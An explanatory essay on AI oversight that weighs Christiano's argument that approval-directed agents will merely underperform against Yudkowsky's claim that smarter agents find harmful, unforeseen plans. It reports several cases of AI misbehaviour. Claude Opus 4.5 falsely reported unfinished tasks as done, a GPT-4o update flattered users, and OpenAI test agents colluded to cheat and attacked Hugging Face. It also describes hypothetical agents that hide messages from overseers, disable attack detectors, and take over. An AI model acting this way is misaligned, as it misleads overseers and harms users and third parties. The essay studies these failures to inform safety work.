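# When an AI agent is smarter than its overseer: will it underperform or fail in ways nobody foresaw?

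## The two predictions and how to tell them apart

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses its own actions to carry out a task, such as fixing a program or rebooking a flight. Someone, usually the developer or the user, has to judge whether the agent does the task well, which gets harder once the agent is better at the task than they are. AI safety researchers disagree about what happens then. Some expect the agent to do less good than it could, which is wasteful but repairable. Others expect it to fail in ways that nobody foresaw, and sometimes too late for the damage to be repaired.

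The researcher Paul Christiano made the milder prediction in 2014, in an essay that survives as *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a former website of explanatory articles, many of them on AI safety. He imagines an agent, Arthur, who estimates how highly his human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls such an agent approval-directed, whereas a goal-directed agent picks actions for the outcomes it expects them to produce. If Arthur is smarter than Hugh expects, Christiano argues, the only result is that Arthur can't use all his intelligence, because he takes only actions that would look good to Hugh. He calls this a serious problem, but one that trial and error can fix and that doesn't lead to "surprising failure modes".

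The opposing claim is that a smarter agent will find plans its overseer never considered. In *Unforeseen maximum*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a designer who gives an AI a goal because the best way to meet it seems to be something nice. The AI then finds a higher-scoring way that the designer never imagined and would hate. Arbital's *Context disaster* adds that the agent behaves well while it is weak because the bad plans are out of its reach. By the time it is capable enough to reach them, it may also be able to resist correction.

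Yudkowsky mostly has goal-directed agents in mind, and Christiano largely agrees with him about those, since he thinks a badly specified goal produces a system actively opposed to its users. So much of the dispute is about whether anyone can build an agent that really works like Arthur. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year later, Christiano himself granted that an agent trained on people's ratings of the actions it shows them may arrive at actions that distort the judgement of whoever looks at them. Steven Byrnes, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), points to another difficulty. An agent weighs far too many plans for a human to rate each one, so it has to consult a learned model of Hugh, and that model may rate plans differently from the real Hugh.

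### The terms

Suppose a woman hires a builder to redo her bathroom while she is at work. The builder is the *agent*, who chooses the actions, and she is the *overseer*, who rates, approves or corrects them. An AI's overseer may be a person, a team or a weaker AI. The woman wants a bathroom that stays dry for twenty years, but she can't watch every pipe go in, so she checks that the tiles are straight and the tap runs. Those checks are a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what she wants. For an AI agent, the proxy is a rating, a reward or a test score.

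*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives an example of a familiar way that proxies go wrong. A software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard looks better but customers still encounter the same faults.

The builder's *option set* is every plan he can think of and carry out. Ability and access both enlarge it. A master plumber with the house keys and the owner's credit card has a much larger set than an apprentice with a spanner, including more ways to do a good job and more ways to hide a bad one. An overseer who knows less than the agent can't list everything in the agent's set. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of an eleventh-century householder who would understand cooling a house with river water but couldn't tell from a sketch of an air conditioner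 that it was a good idea.

The *baseline* is the bathroom the woman would have had if she had hired nobody. For AI, it is the outcome in which nobody runs the agent, which Arbital's page on context disasters assigns a value of zero. Let V be the value of the actual outcome by the overseer's own standards, and V<sub>max</sub> the highest value the agent could have achieved. *Underperformance* means 0 ≤ V < V<sub>max</sub>. A crooked shelf is underperformance. A leak that brings down the kitchen ceiling makes V negative, because she would have been better off keeping the old bathroom. An *unanticipated failure* is a failure of a kind the overseer had not considered when designing, testing or approving the agent, however much or little damage it does.

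When she walks round, lists the faults, calls the builder back and looks again, she is using *iterative correction*. AI developers do the same when they run an agent, notice its errors, retrain or patch it, and run it again. Most engineering works like this, but *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* points out that the method fails when nobody can see the fault. Leaded petrol, for example, made engines run more smoothly, and a test would have had to run for decades, at large scale, to reveal the harm.

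### How bad, and how surprising

The dispute treats two questions as one: how bad the outcome is compared with the baseline, and whether the overseer had considered that kind of failure. Christiano predicts a mild outcome of a kind the overseer had considered, while Yudkowsky predicts a harmful one that the overseer had not. But mild failures can also be surprises, and harmful failures are sometimes of a kind the overseer had considered.

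| | Outcome no worse than the baseline | Outcome worse than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer had considered this kind of failure** | Claude Opus 4.5 stops a long task early and reports it as finished | A GPT-4o update flatters users and urges them to act on impulse |
| **Overseer had not considered it** | OpenAI's models fill their answers with goblins | OpenAI's test agents help one another cheat and attack an outside company |

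Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, described the early stopping in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). On large, loosely specified tasks, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and claimed to have finished. Greenblatt once asked it to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, and it skipped substantial parts without mentioning them. Users already knew about the problem and had workarounds. Half a project is usually worth more than none, so this case is above the baseline, though somebody who relied on the false report could easily end up below it.

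The flattery is the harmful failure that people foresaw. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update of 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions, and that the company began to withdraw it three days later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI as admitting that staff had discussed the risk "for a while" but had not made it an explicit part of their hands-on testing. Placing the case below the baseline of no chatbot is a judgement, because OpenAI described concerns about mental health and risky behaviour but did not measure how many users would have been better off without one.

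*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless fault that OpenAI corrected slowly and only in part, and that had nothing to do with the model being smarter than its makers. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff eventually traced the habit to a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the habit came back and the company had to suppress it in its coding tool with a written instruction.

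Unforeseen behaviour can even be good work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a test in which the model plays an airline's service agent and is supposed to refuse to change a basic economy booking. The model instead upgraded the cabin and then changed the flights, both of which the airline's written policy allowed. The test counted this as a failure because its designers had not thought of that route. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model stopped doing this once the policy stated that it was meant to rule out every path to a change. The customer benefited, but an airline that was serious about its rule might object.

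The remaining cell is the hardest to fill with a clear example. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July 2026 and launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an independent investigation, says that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had been using an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Whether this counts as unanticipated depends on how specific a prediction we require. Cheating on tests was a well-known kind of failure, and the separate sandboxes suggest that OpenAI had given some thought to containment. It would have been much harder to foresee that a cheating scheme would spread across sandboxes and grow into an attack on another company.

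So whether a failure counts as foreseen depends on how finely one divides failures into kinds. If the kinds are broad enough, every failure was foreseen. Yudkowsky calls unforeseen maxima a *foreseeable* difficulty because designers can know they have probably missed some bad option without being able to name it. A workable rule is to count a failure as considered only if the overseer had described it precisely enough to write a test for it. OpenAI could have tested for flattery, but nobody can write a test for "the agent does something we haven't thought of".

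### Worse work that the overseer can't recognise

For trial and error to work, failures must be mild and the overseer must notice them. An overseer might mistake poor but harmless work for good work and correct nothing. Christiano's essay considers a version of this in which the overseer, Hugh, is apathetic and rates actions carelessly. It predicts that the agent, Arthur, would then behave lackadaisically and that Hugh would soon notice, unless Hugh had deliberately approved of actions that concealed the mistake.

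Greenblatt's experience gives that prediction mixed support. He found that AI output was coming to look good faster than it was becoming good, especially where checking is hard, and that he would often believe a project was going well and learn much later that it wasn't. Having another AI check the work helped less than one might hope. Runs in which the AI cheated and overstated its results accomplished less but looked better, so the reviewer's verdict could be a poor guide to real progress. On the other hand, when Greenblatt asked the model directly whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not, so an overseer who thought to ask could easily find that fault.

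An overseer may also make the opposite mistake, rejecting the air conditioner and approving the river water, and never learn what the house could have been like with the air conditioner. This is the loss Christiano has in mind, and it doesn't show up in the ratings because the rejected plan is never tried.

An overseer who sees only weak work can't tell whether the agent lacks the ability to do better, has ability that the overseer's ratings give it no reason to use, or is deliberately hiding what it can do. Arbital quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with a con man. Asking a stranger for five-dollar bills on Tuesday doesn't show whether you can trust him with a billion-dollar transaction on Wednesday, because an honest man and a con man would both hand them over. Observations that both hypotheses predict equally well can't favour either. Greenblatt doubts that the models he used were sabotaging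 anything and blames training that rewarded apparent success, but he also says that in many of his examples he can't tell how much of the problem was due to ability and how much to alignment. A long record of mild underperformance therefore supports Christiano less than it seems to, unless there is also evidence about why the agent fell short.

### What each view predicts as the gap widens

When the agent is only slightly smarter than its overseer, both views predict much the same small, fixable faults. Their predictions diverge as the gap grows. This is why critics of current safety work, as *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* (2026) reports, attack the assumption that lessons from weaker-than-human systems will carry over to systems that surpass us. Surprises alone can't show which view is right, because even a program less competent than a human can surprise people by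 searching where they don't, as Arbital's page on uncontainability notes. The test is whether harmful surprises become more common as the gap widens.

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky drew up a list of tests, but these follow from what each assumes:

- **Value of the outcome.** On Christiano's view the agent falls further and further short of what it could achieve, but V stays at zero or above. On Yudkowsky's, V looks healthy up to some level of ability and then some outcomes turn negative.
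- **Rating against reality.** If Christiano is right, the overseer's ratings and an independent measure of value should level off together. If Yudkowsky is right, the ratings go on rising after the real value has started to fall.
- **Kinds of failure.** Christiano expects more of the faults already on the overseer's list. Yudkowsky expects a growing share that nobody had listed.
- **What happens after a correction.** For Christiano a fault, once fixed, stays fixed when the agent gets smarter. For Yudkowsky the more capable agent finds a neighbouring route to the same end, or a new fault appears that earlier testing gave no sign of.
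- **Time to discovery.** Christiano needs overseers to go on noticing mistakes quickly. A lengthening delay would count against him even if every mistake were mild.
- **Type of agent.** Christiano's prediction covers approval-directed agents only, so they should fail more gently than goal-directed ones of equal ability. If learned approval is just one more proxy, the difference should shrink as ability grows.

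Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that the early stopping, overselling and similar behaviour he saw will be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks comparably demanding for the AIs of that time, and about a 45% chance that it will be virtually gone. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing one. Success on easily checked tasks would fit both views, so hard-to-check tasks are the better test.

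## The argument that a smarter agent will merely underperform

Christiano published his essay on approval-directed agents on 1 December 2014, several years before companies began training chatbots on people's ratings. The essay is a thought experiment, and he admits that he doesn't know what a sophisticated AI would look like inside. His argument depends on how the agent picks its actions.

### How Arthur picks an action

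The ratings that Arthur predicts run from 0 to 1. In the copy of the essay on Arbital, each one is the answer Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Written as a formula, Arthur's rule is:

a* = the action a with the highest E[r(a)]

Here r(a) is the rating Hugh would give to action a, and E is Arthur's expectation, the average over the ratings he thinks Hugh might give. An action's consequences matter only to the extent that Hugh would consider them when rating it. Hugh rates very few actions himself. A thousand copies of Arthur can work in his absence by predicting the ratings he would have given.

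Christiano concludes that the less able of Arthur and Hugh limits how good the decisions are, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both. If Arthur could beat any chess grandmaster and Hugh is a decent club player, Arthur plays the moves Hugh would choose after hours of thought. If Arthur is the weaker player, he can't work out what those moves would be, so he plays worse ones.

This limits a brilliant Arthur less than it seems to, because the Hugh in the formula can be much more able than the ordinary Hugh. Christiano gives him more time than any real decision would justify, along with powerful computers and a staff of assistants. Hugh can also rate much smaller decisions, such as which line of play Arthur should examine next. Arthur makes billions of these, and together they may produce far better chess than Hugh could play. Arthur can also help Hugh specify a better overseer,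 who then supervises a better Arthur. For these reasons, Christiano expected the design to deliver most of the benefits of goal-directed agents.

Hugh does have to choose his ratings carefully. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive over a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. Driving then has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives, despite the 1% risk of collapse. Hugh can prevent this by penalising needless caution only slightly. For example, if he always rates staying put 0.995, Arthur stays put. So an approval-directed agent can do something disastrous even when its overseer is well-informed and well-meaning, because the overseer chose the wrong ratings.

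### Why careless ratings lead to careless work

Suppose Hugh owns a bookshop and builds a goal-directed AI agent to handle the ordering. If he tells it to raise the sales figure in his weekly report, the agent may discover that it can record orders as sales. It then has a reason to deceive Hugh, because once he finds out, he will change the goal and the figure will drop. Christiano thinks a slightly wrong goal sets an agent against its users in this way.

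Suppose the AI is Arthur, and Hugh is so bored with the shop that he would approve any order list that looked roughly right. Arthur produces such lists, and the shelves fill up with books nobody wants. When Hugh looks at the shelves and asks what happened, Arthur again does whatever Hugh would rate highest, which is now to give a straight answer. Arthur gains nothing by protecting his earlier work, because he isn't trying to build up approval over time.

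In a follow-up essay on Arbital, Christiano applied the same reasoning to switching an agent off. An approval-directed agent shuts down if its user would rate that more highly than staying on, even if the agent believes it could serve the user better by staying on. It doesn't need a separate goal of obeying the off switch.

He expected most other mistakes to be mild too. If Arthur can't work out what Hugh wants, he will probably be inert, and even a weak reasoner can learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him. When Arthur is unsure, he can ask, since Hugh would approve of that.

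The bookshop story depends on Arthur being content with "roughly right". If Arthur can predict a bored Hugh very well, he also knows that Hugh enjoys compliments on his taste in books. The result then looks less like slacking and more like the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. Hugh may also take longer to look at the shelves if he is flattered.

### Four points lost

Suppose Arthur has become smarter than Hugh expected and can think of two plans for the shop, an ordinary Plan A and a brilliant Plan B. Hugh can't follow the reasoning behind Plan B, and he gives lower marks to plans he can't follow.

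| | Hugh's rating | True value |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 6 | 6 |
| **Plan B** | 3 | 10 |

Arthur takes plan A, which is worth 6, when plan B would have been worth 10. Hugh misses out on 4 points but is still 6 points above the baseline. If Arthur becomes smarter and improves plan B until it is worth 50, Hugh may still rate it 3, in which case Arthur still takes plan A. Hugh then misses out on 44 points instead of 4, but he is no worse off than before.

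This works because Hugh's mistakes all go in one direction. Let v(a) be the true value of a plan and r(a) Hugh's rating of it, and suppose that Hugh never rates any plan above its true value. Then whatever plan a* Arthur picks,

v(a*) ≥ r(a*) ≥ r(A) = 6

The first step holds because Hugh never overrates a plan, and the second because Arthur picks the plan with the highest rating. Both hold however many more plans Arthur thinks of, so a smarter Arthur can waste more of his ability but can't push the outcome below 6.

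Suppose Arthur also thinks of plan C, which would burn the shop down but which Hugh would rate 8 because he misunderstands it. Arthur takes plan C. One overrated plan like this is enough to break the guarantee. To support his prediction, Christiano therefore needs a reason to expect that Arthur won't find such plans, or won't take them if he does.

### The pseudo-genie

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this at the end of 2015, in the comments under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page about AIs that carry out orders of limited scope, such as painting a car pink. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such an AI a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. Yudkowsky thought that a genie that takes orders from people, describes its plans and lets them check the consequences would quite plausibly be much easier to build safely than a sovereign. Christiano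 doubted that having real people give the orders added much safety, and he thought it would soon become impractical because someone would have to take part in every medium- or long-term decision.

Christiano described a "pseudo-genie" to isolate the disagreement. It is a modified version of a genie that behaves safely when people supervise it. Whenever the original genie would consult a person, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability. Otherwise, it predicts what the person would have said and proceeds as if they had said it.

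Christiano accepted that the pseudo-genie would sometimes predict wrongly, but he thought that "the resulting failures don't look malignant". Both men feared a catastrophe in which a capable system works hard towards goals that no human shares, and Christiano couldn't see why misjudging a person would cause one. He thought the agent would more likely spend a while doing something that wasn't quite what the person wanted. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought the pseudo-genie would predict that Christiano would give instructions leading to his own death, since it doesn't take a deep understanding of human values to see that he wouldn't.

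He also thought a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, could learn to flag most instructions that a person would vigorously object to. But if something were optimising the plans to get past the classifier, he allowed that "indeed something may go wrong", though he thought this should never happen.

For Yudkowsky, that exception was the usual case. He thought early genies could make errors about people that no sophisticated person would make, but his objection to later, more capable ones applied even if they predicted people correctly. An approval-directed agent searches for a proposal that Hugh will approve. There may be an extreme proposal that Hugh would approve by mistake and that would kill him. A powerful enough search finds it, and the agent correctly predicts that Hugh will approve it. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to add a refinement that ruled out that case, and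 the two of them to go back and forth without settling the matter.

Christiano instead narrowed what he was defending to two claims about the pseudo-genie:

- The weak claim is that it will have no catastrophic failure unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie fails catastrophically too.
- The strong claim is that, if the person behaves sensibly, it will have no catastrophic failure unless it makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong, or the original genie fails catastrophically too.

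Neither claim rules out the approval of a fatal proposal. If a search can find a proposal that the real Hugh would wrongly approve, a genie that asks the real Hugh can kill him in the same way, and both claims make an exception for failures of the original genie. Christiano acknowledged that he was arguing only that someone who already had an AI that worked well with human involvement could remove most of that involvement without ruining the AI. He called this about one step of ten in his approach.

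Yudkowsky (2015), in a reply dated 31 December, mostly accepted the weak claim. He added that a person who hasn't actually seen the previous 99 questions may answer the next one differently from a person who has. He also doubted that the genies people would want to build could reliably predict humans at the most critical moments.

Yudkowsky's main objection to the strong claim was that a mistake that is obvious to a human can still be a reasonable one for an AI to make. Suppose there are ten barrels that the human can look into and the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the human says "red". The tenth contains white balls. The AI predicts "red", which the human can see is badly wrong, but the AI couldn't have learned from the earlier answers that this barrel was different. Yudkowsky thought that some human values might be like the tenth barrel, and that this was the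 reason to keep asking real people.

Yudkowsky worried more about small errors that add up. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of raising some vital objection in any given round of instructions. Over 100 independent rounds, the chance that they raise it at least once is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. But the most likely response in each round is no objection, so a pseudo-genie that always acts on the most likely response will never predict the objection. The whole run may be catastrophic even though each prediction is reasonable. An agent that sampled its predictions in proportion to their probability would avoid this particular problem. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that a person who has kept quiet for 99 rounds becomes very likely to object in the last, so leaving the objection out would be a large error. He replied that there might be no last round, only a gradual decline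 over a million rounds.

By the end, the two men broadly agreed that replacing a person with good predictions of that person adds little danger, but they still disagreed about how good the predictions would be. They did not settle whether a powerful agent can safely search for actions a real person would approve of, a question that matters more for plan C.

### What the argument assumes

For a smarter agent merely to underperform, several things have to be true at once:

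- **The agent's goals.** Arthur picks each action for its predicted rating alone, and doesn't care about later ratings or about how things turn out. The parts of Arthur that do the predicting and planning have no goals of their own either.
- **The agent's competence.** Arthur predicts Hugh well, or else makes clumsy errors that don't favour harmful plans. His search doesn't single out the plans that Hugh overrates.
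- **The overseer's understanding.** Hugh may reject good plans that he can't follow, but he doesn't approve bad ones. He also notices poor work, and he can correct it before the damage becomes serious, a condition that researchers have since made precise as the low-stakes setting.

Greater ability makes some of these conditions easier to satisfy and others harder. A smarter Arthur predicts Hugh more accurately, which is why Christiano wasn't much worried about misunderstandings. But Arthur also considers more plans, including more that Hugh would misjudge.

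### Doubts that Christiano raised himself

Christiano already had something like plan C in mind in 2014. In the essay on Arbital, he writes that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent that maximises Hugh's approval might find and take those actions. His remedy was to make Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed as well. Arthur would then pursue a line of thought only if Hugh would approve, and Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for weaknesses in his own judgement.

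When Christiano republished the essay years later, one reader objected that this seemed only to move the errors down a level, since Hugh can misjudge a line of thought as easily as an action. Another pointed out that a computer powerful enough to show a simulated Hugh every possible sequence of actions would find one whose description brainwashed him into approving. Someone replied that there is less room for this if Hugh rates single actions, and that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever proposes them. That may be good advice for designers, but it doesn't help if Arthur turns out to be smarter than Hugh expected.

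Christiano was also unsure whether anyone could build an intelligent Arthur without him developing goals. To predict Hugh, Arthur has to decide which calculations to run, and if he chooses them because they will help him predict, he is already pursuing a goal internally. Christiano called this probably the most important question for further research. He guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

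It developed in the direction he trusted least. The essay distinguishes an Arthur who can answer questions in ordinary language from one who has to learn what approval means from examples of Hugh's ratings. Christiano was less comfortable with the second and wouldn't have wanted to use it when the stakes were high. He was even more doubtful about black-box search, in which developers try out many possible agents and keep those that behave well, with little idea of how they work. He wrote that an agent that earns approval in every test might not seek approval elsewhere, just as humans don't reliably maximise the number of their descendants.

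Christiano later changed his mind about part of this. In notes added to the essay, he said that black-box search probably could produce approval-directed agents, as could gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train neural networks. His main priority was still to handle this case or find out what stood in the way. Modern language models are trained by gradient descent, so whether they would fail as gracefully as the original essay described depends on a research programme that Christiano had not finished. Yudkowsky later criticised a central part of that programme, a plan for building stronger overseers out of weaker ones. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Christiano agreed that the difficulties were legitimate, but he didn't see why Yudkowsky apparently thought them about as hard as solving the whole problem from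 scratch.

Christiano's general answer to such doubts was to find out by trying. In another discussion on Arbital, he proposed turning as many safety problems as possible into things for an AI to learn, such as which side effects a person would object to, so that experiments could show how hard each one is. Yudkowsky agreed that both approaches were worth trying, but he worried that nobody could test the disagreement before a mistake would be fatal. A simple system might learn the concept perfectly because its test problems resembled its training problems, and its success would be little evidence about a far more capable system, which is the worry behind context disasters. Christiano has since argued that many methods allow for earlier tests. For example, if a safety method requires researchers to understand a model's internals, they can check whether they understand models that aren't yet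 dangerous.

### What the overseer has to know

To rate Arthur's actions well, Hugh needs to know what Arthur knows. In his follow-up essay on Arbital, Christiano imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Hugh can rate the choice well without knowing where the diamond is, as long as he can work out which box is more likely to contain it, given the AI's evidence and at least as much thought as the AI has given it. The choice he rates highest is then also the best one the AI could have made. Christiano thought this far more practical than asking Hugh to judge the whole future of the world, but Hugh has more to learn as Arthur gets smarter.

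Arbital's *Informed oversight* treats this as a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents, even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. The ratings given by Hugh, the overseer, are good enough if Arthur, the agent, can't predict in which direction they will be wrong. If he can, the highest-rated action may no longer be the most valuable one. Arthur may well be able to predict the direction, because he may think of things while choosing an action that Hugh never does.

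In one example, the agent has to fill in part of a Sudoku grid, and it solves the whole puzzle but shows the overseer only a few of the numbers. The overseer can solve Sudokus too, but may reach a different solution, and so can't tell whether these numbers belong to any valid solution. In another, the agent has to produce pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. The overseer can't detect such messages, so it gives clean pictures and tampered ones the same score.

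A comment on the same page points out a difference between these cases. The Sudoku solver can prove that its work is good by showing the full grid, so the overseer only has to ask for it. An agent can give a short proof that a picture contains a hidden message, but not that it contains none, and an agent that hid a message has no reason to supply that proof. The overseer is likely to reject good work in the Sudoku case, as Hugh does with plan B, and to approve bad work in the cat case, as he does with plan C.

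More intelligence won't always help the overseer. In a mathematical version of the Sudoku problem, the agent picks a starting number and turns it into a string of digits with a one-way function, which is easy to compute and extremely hard to reverse. The overseer sees only the string and has to decide whether a certain kind of starting number produced it. The agent knows the answer because it chose the number, but even a much smarter overseer would not. The overseer could try to read the agent's thoughts as well as its answer, but somebody would have to understand how the agent thinks.

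### The cost of saying no

When a reader suggested that Hugh could give a low rating to anything he doesn't understand, Christiano gave two reasons why this isn't enough. First, every action has some consequences that we foresee and others that we don't, so no clear line separates the actions we understand from the rest. Second, some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and he thought that intelligent behaviour may depend heavily on them. Hugh could wait until better tools let him understand such an action, but by then Arthur would have thought of new ones that were even harder to understand.

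The history of aspirin suggests how much people could lose by refusing whatever they can't explain. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and nobody knew how it relieved pain until the early 1970s. Doctors who refused to prescribe anything they couldn't explain would have kept it from their patients for about seventy years. Christiano's own example, from an interview, is an AI that wants to build a particle accelerator in a particular way and gives a physics argument that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it works, or they can refuse and permanently give up a large range of things that the AI could have done for them.

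An overseer who refuses plans gives up more as the agent improves, and rivals may not refuse. If the bookshop across the road lets its AI carry out plan B, it gets 10 points and Hugh gets 6. So Hugh will be tempted to judge plans by their results, as doctors did with aspirin. But an AI, unlike aspirin, can choose its effects to impress the person judging it. Christiano describes someone who wants an AI to protect a computer from attack and rewards it whenever there seems to have been no attack. The AI looks for actions that will lead its owner to conclude that nothing happened, and one of these is to disable whatever would have detected the attack.

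Hugh could promise never to reward results and to judge every action in advance, but Christiano conceded that this might not remove the danger. A sensible overseer approves many actions because similar ones have turned out well before, and if some of those only seemed to turn out well, the same danger returns. An overseer who ignores past experience avoids this danger but gets less useful work out of the agent. As Arthur becomes smarter relative to Hugh, Hugh has to choose between accepting larger losses in performance and relying on evidence that Arthur can influence. Christiano's prediction that Arthur will merely underperform holds only while Hugh accepts those losses.

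### What economists say about clever agents

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. They ask what a principal, the person who delegates a task, loses when the agent has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same framework to groups of AI agents when both conditions hold.

The economist Robin Hanson drew on this work in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* to argue, against Christiano, that smarter agents cause only modest losses. Christiano had by then described a future in which AI systems become extremely good at raising whatever people can measure, such as profits, while people slowly lose control over where society is going. In his account, some systems may eventually seize power. That account is compatible with his earlier hopes for Arthur, because the systems it describes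 weren't built to choose each action by how much an overseer would approve of it.

Hanson focuses on agency rents, the extra that an agent earns because the principal can't see everything it knows and does. He thinks these rents, and the other losses from delegation, plausibly grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If the principal loses 10 when an agent produces 100, it would lose about 100 when an agent produces 1,000, and the amount it keeps would rise from 90 to about 900. Smarter agents would leave people worse off only if the losses grew faster than the gains, and Hanson knew of no support for this in a very large academic literature. Economists usually assume perfectly rational agents, which he takes to mean infinitely smart ones, and they still typically find limited losses.

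Hanson asks his readers to picture a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom. He suspects the child would do better with smart ministers than with stupid ones, and says that anyone who thinks AI agents are radically different should have to show why.

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined how far the economic models apply, and asked Christiano whether his story needed unusually high rents. He said that ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems rich and influential as a group, and that the danger lay in what they might do with that influence later, particularly if they came into conflict with humans. Economic models measure how much an agent can extract from its principal while it does the job, but leave out what it does with the proceeds. Hanson's example of a young monarch also fits Edward V of England, who was twelve when he became king in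 April 1483. His uncle Richard, an able soldier and administrator, became his protector and had taken the throne by the end of June. One usurper can't refute a claim about ministers in general, but keeping Richard's rents modest would not have protected Edward.

Carlier and Davidson had a more basic objection to using these models against Yudkowsky. Nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they exclude any plan the principal hasn't thought of. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is easy to write a model without that assumption. Suppose a principal rewards an agent for removing carbon dioxide from the air and believes there is only one way to do it. If the agent knows of a second way, a chemical reaction that would indirectly kill everyone, the principal may be rewarding the agent for using it. Garrett thought economists may have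 given this case little attention because the conclusion follows so directly.

The few economic models with an unaware principal give Yudkowsky's view little support either. In one, an employer doesn't realise that a worker can improve short-term results at the expense of the firm's future. The worker does so and the employer suffers, but only because the economists made the employer unaware. Economists have to assume from the start whether real overseers will miss such actions and how harmful the actions will be. Carlier and Davidson also found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, although this is the situation that matters most for AI. So the modest losses in the literature are weak evidence for Christiano's prediction about Arthur, since most of the models leave out both Arthur's advantage and plan C.

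A little direct evidence comes from a 2023 study by Steve Phelps and R. Ranson, which Phelps describes in a comment under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Agents based on the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did a simple online shopping task, and both overrode the principal's objectives. GPT-3.5, the older model, adjusted its behaviour more subtly to what the principal could and couldn't see, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. In that one comparison, the more capable model wasn't the more opportunistic one. But both models are weak by 2026 standards, and the principal understands online shopping perfectly well.

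Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection to Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*. He argued that human agents behave tolerably because courts, employers or rivals can punish them, and betray their principals when they can get away with it. Carlier and Davidson agreed that most of the models assume enforceable contracts. They thought this less damaging than Armstrong did, partly because people would quickly stop using AI systems if they found they couldn't enforce agreements with them.

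Stopping may not be easy. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared a world that depends on AI to one that has handed its work to 100 billion new employees. If that went badly, he said, the employees might go beyond embezzling a little money and take over the machinery that people would need to give the work to someone else.

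## The argument that a smarter agent will fail in unimagined ways

Yudkowsky argues that a capable enough agent will routinely find harmful but highly rated plans, like plan C, and that its builders won't have thought of them. He developed most of this argument for goal-directed agents, so we also need to ask how much of it applies to Arthur.

### The maximum nobody saw

Suppose a designer wants an AI to make people happy. Happiness is hard to measure, so she tells the AI to produce as many smiles as it can, expecting it to do so by making people happy. The AI finds that it can produce far more smiles by turning all matter within reach into microscopic smiling faces. Yudkowsky calls this an unforeseen maximum and breaks it into three conditions. Let U be the score the AI is trying to raise, V what the designer values, and E an expected amount.

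1. Of all the options the designer thinks of, option x has the highest expected score, E[U | x]. She concludes that the AI will do x.
2. She expects x to do good by her own standards, so E[V | x] > E[V], and she builds the AI.
3. The AI searches a larger set of options, which contains x and also an option y that never occurred to her. Option y scores higher, E[U | y] > E[U | x], but it gives her much less of what she values, or does outright harm.

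The designer may be right about x, but she wrongly assumes that there is no better option than those she can think of.

Yudkowsky's real example comes from the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed there that the best and most moral goal for an AI was to keep getting better at compressing the data from its senses. Compressing data means finding a shorter description of it. For example, a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 would fill a thick book, but one short sentence can describe them. Scientists similarly replace long tables of planetary positions with a law of gravity, so Schmidhuber expected his goal to lead an AI to do science and make art.

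In the question session, Yudkowsky suggested an easier way to score. The AI builds a device that picks a secret key at random, uses it to encrypt a long and very regular string of 1s and 0s, and shows the AI the result. Without the key, the encrypted string looks like noise and the AI can't compress it. Then the device reveals the key, and the AI can compress a million digits into a sentence. This greatly increases the AI's compression score without teaching it anything about the universe, and the AI can immediately repeat the process.

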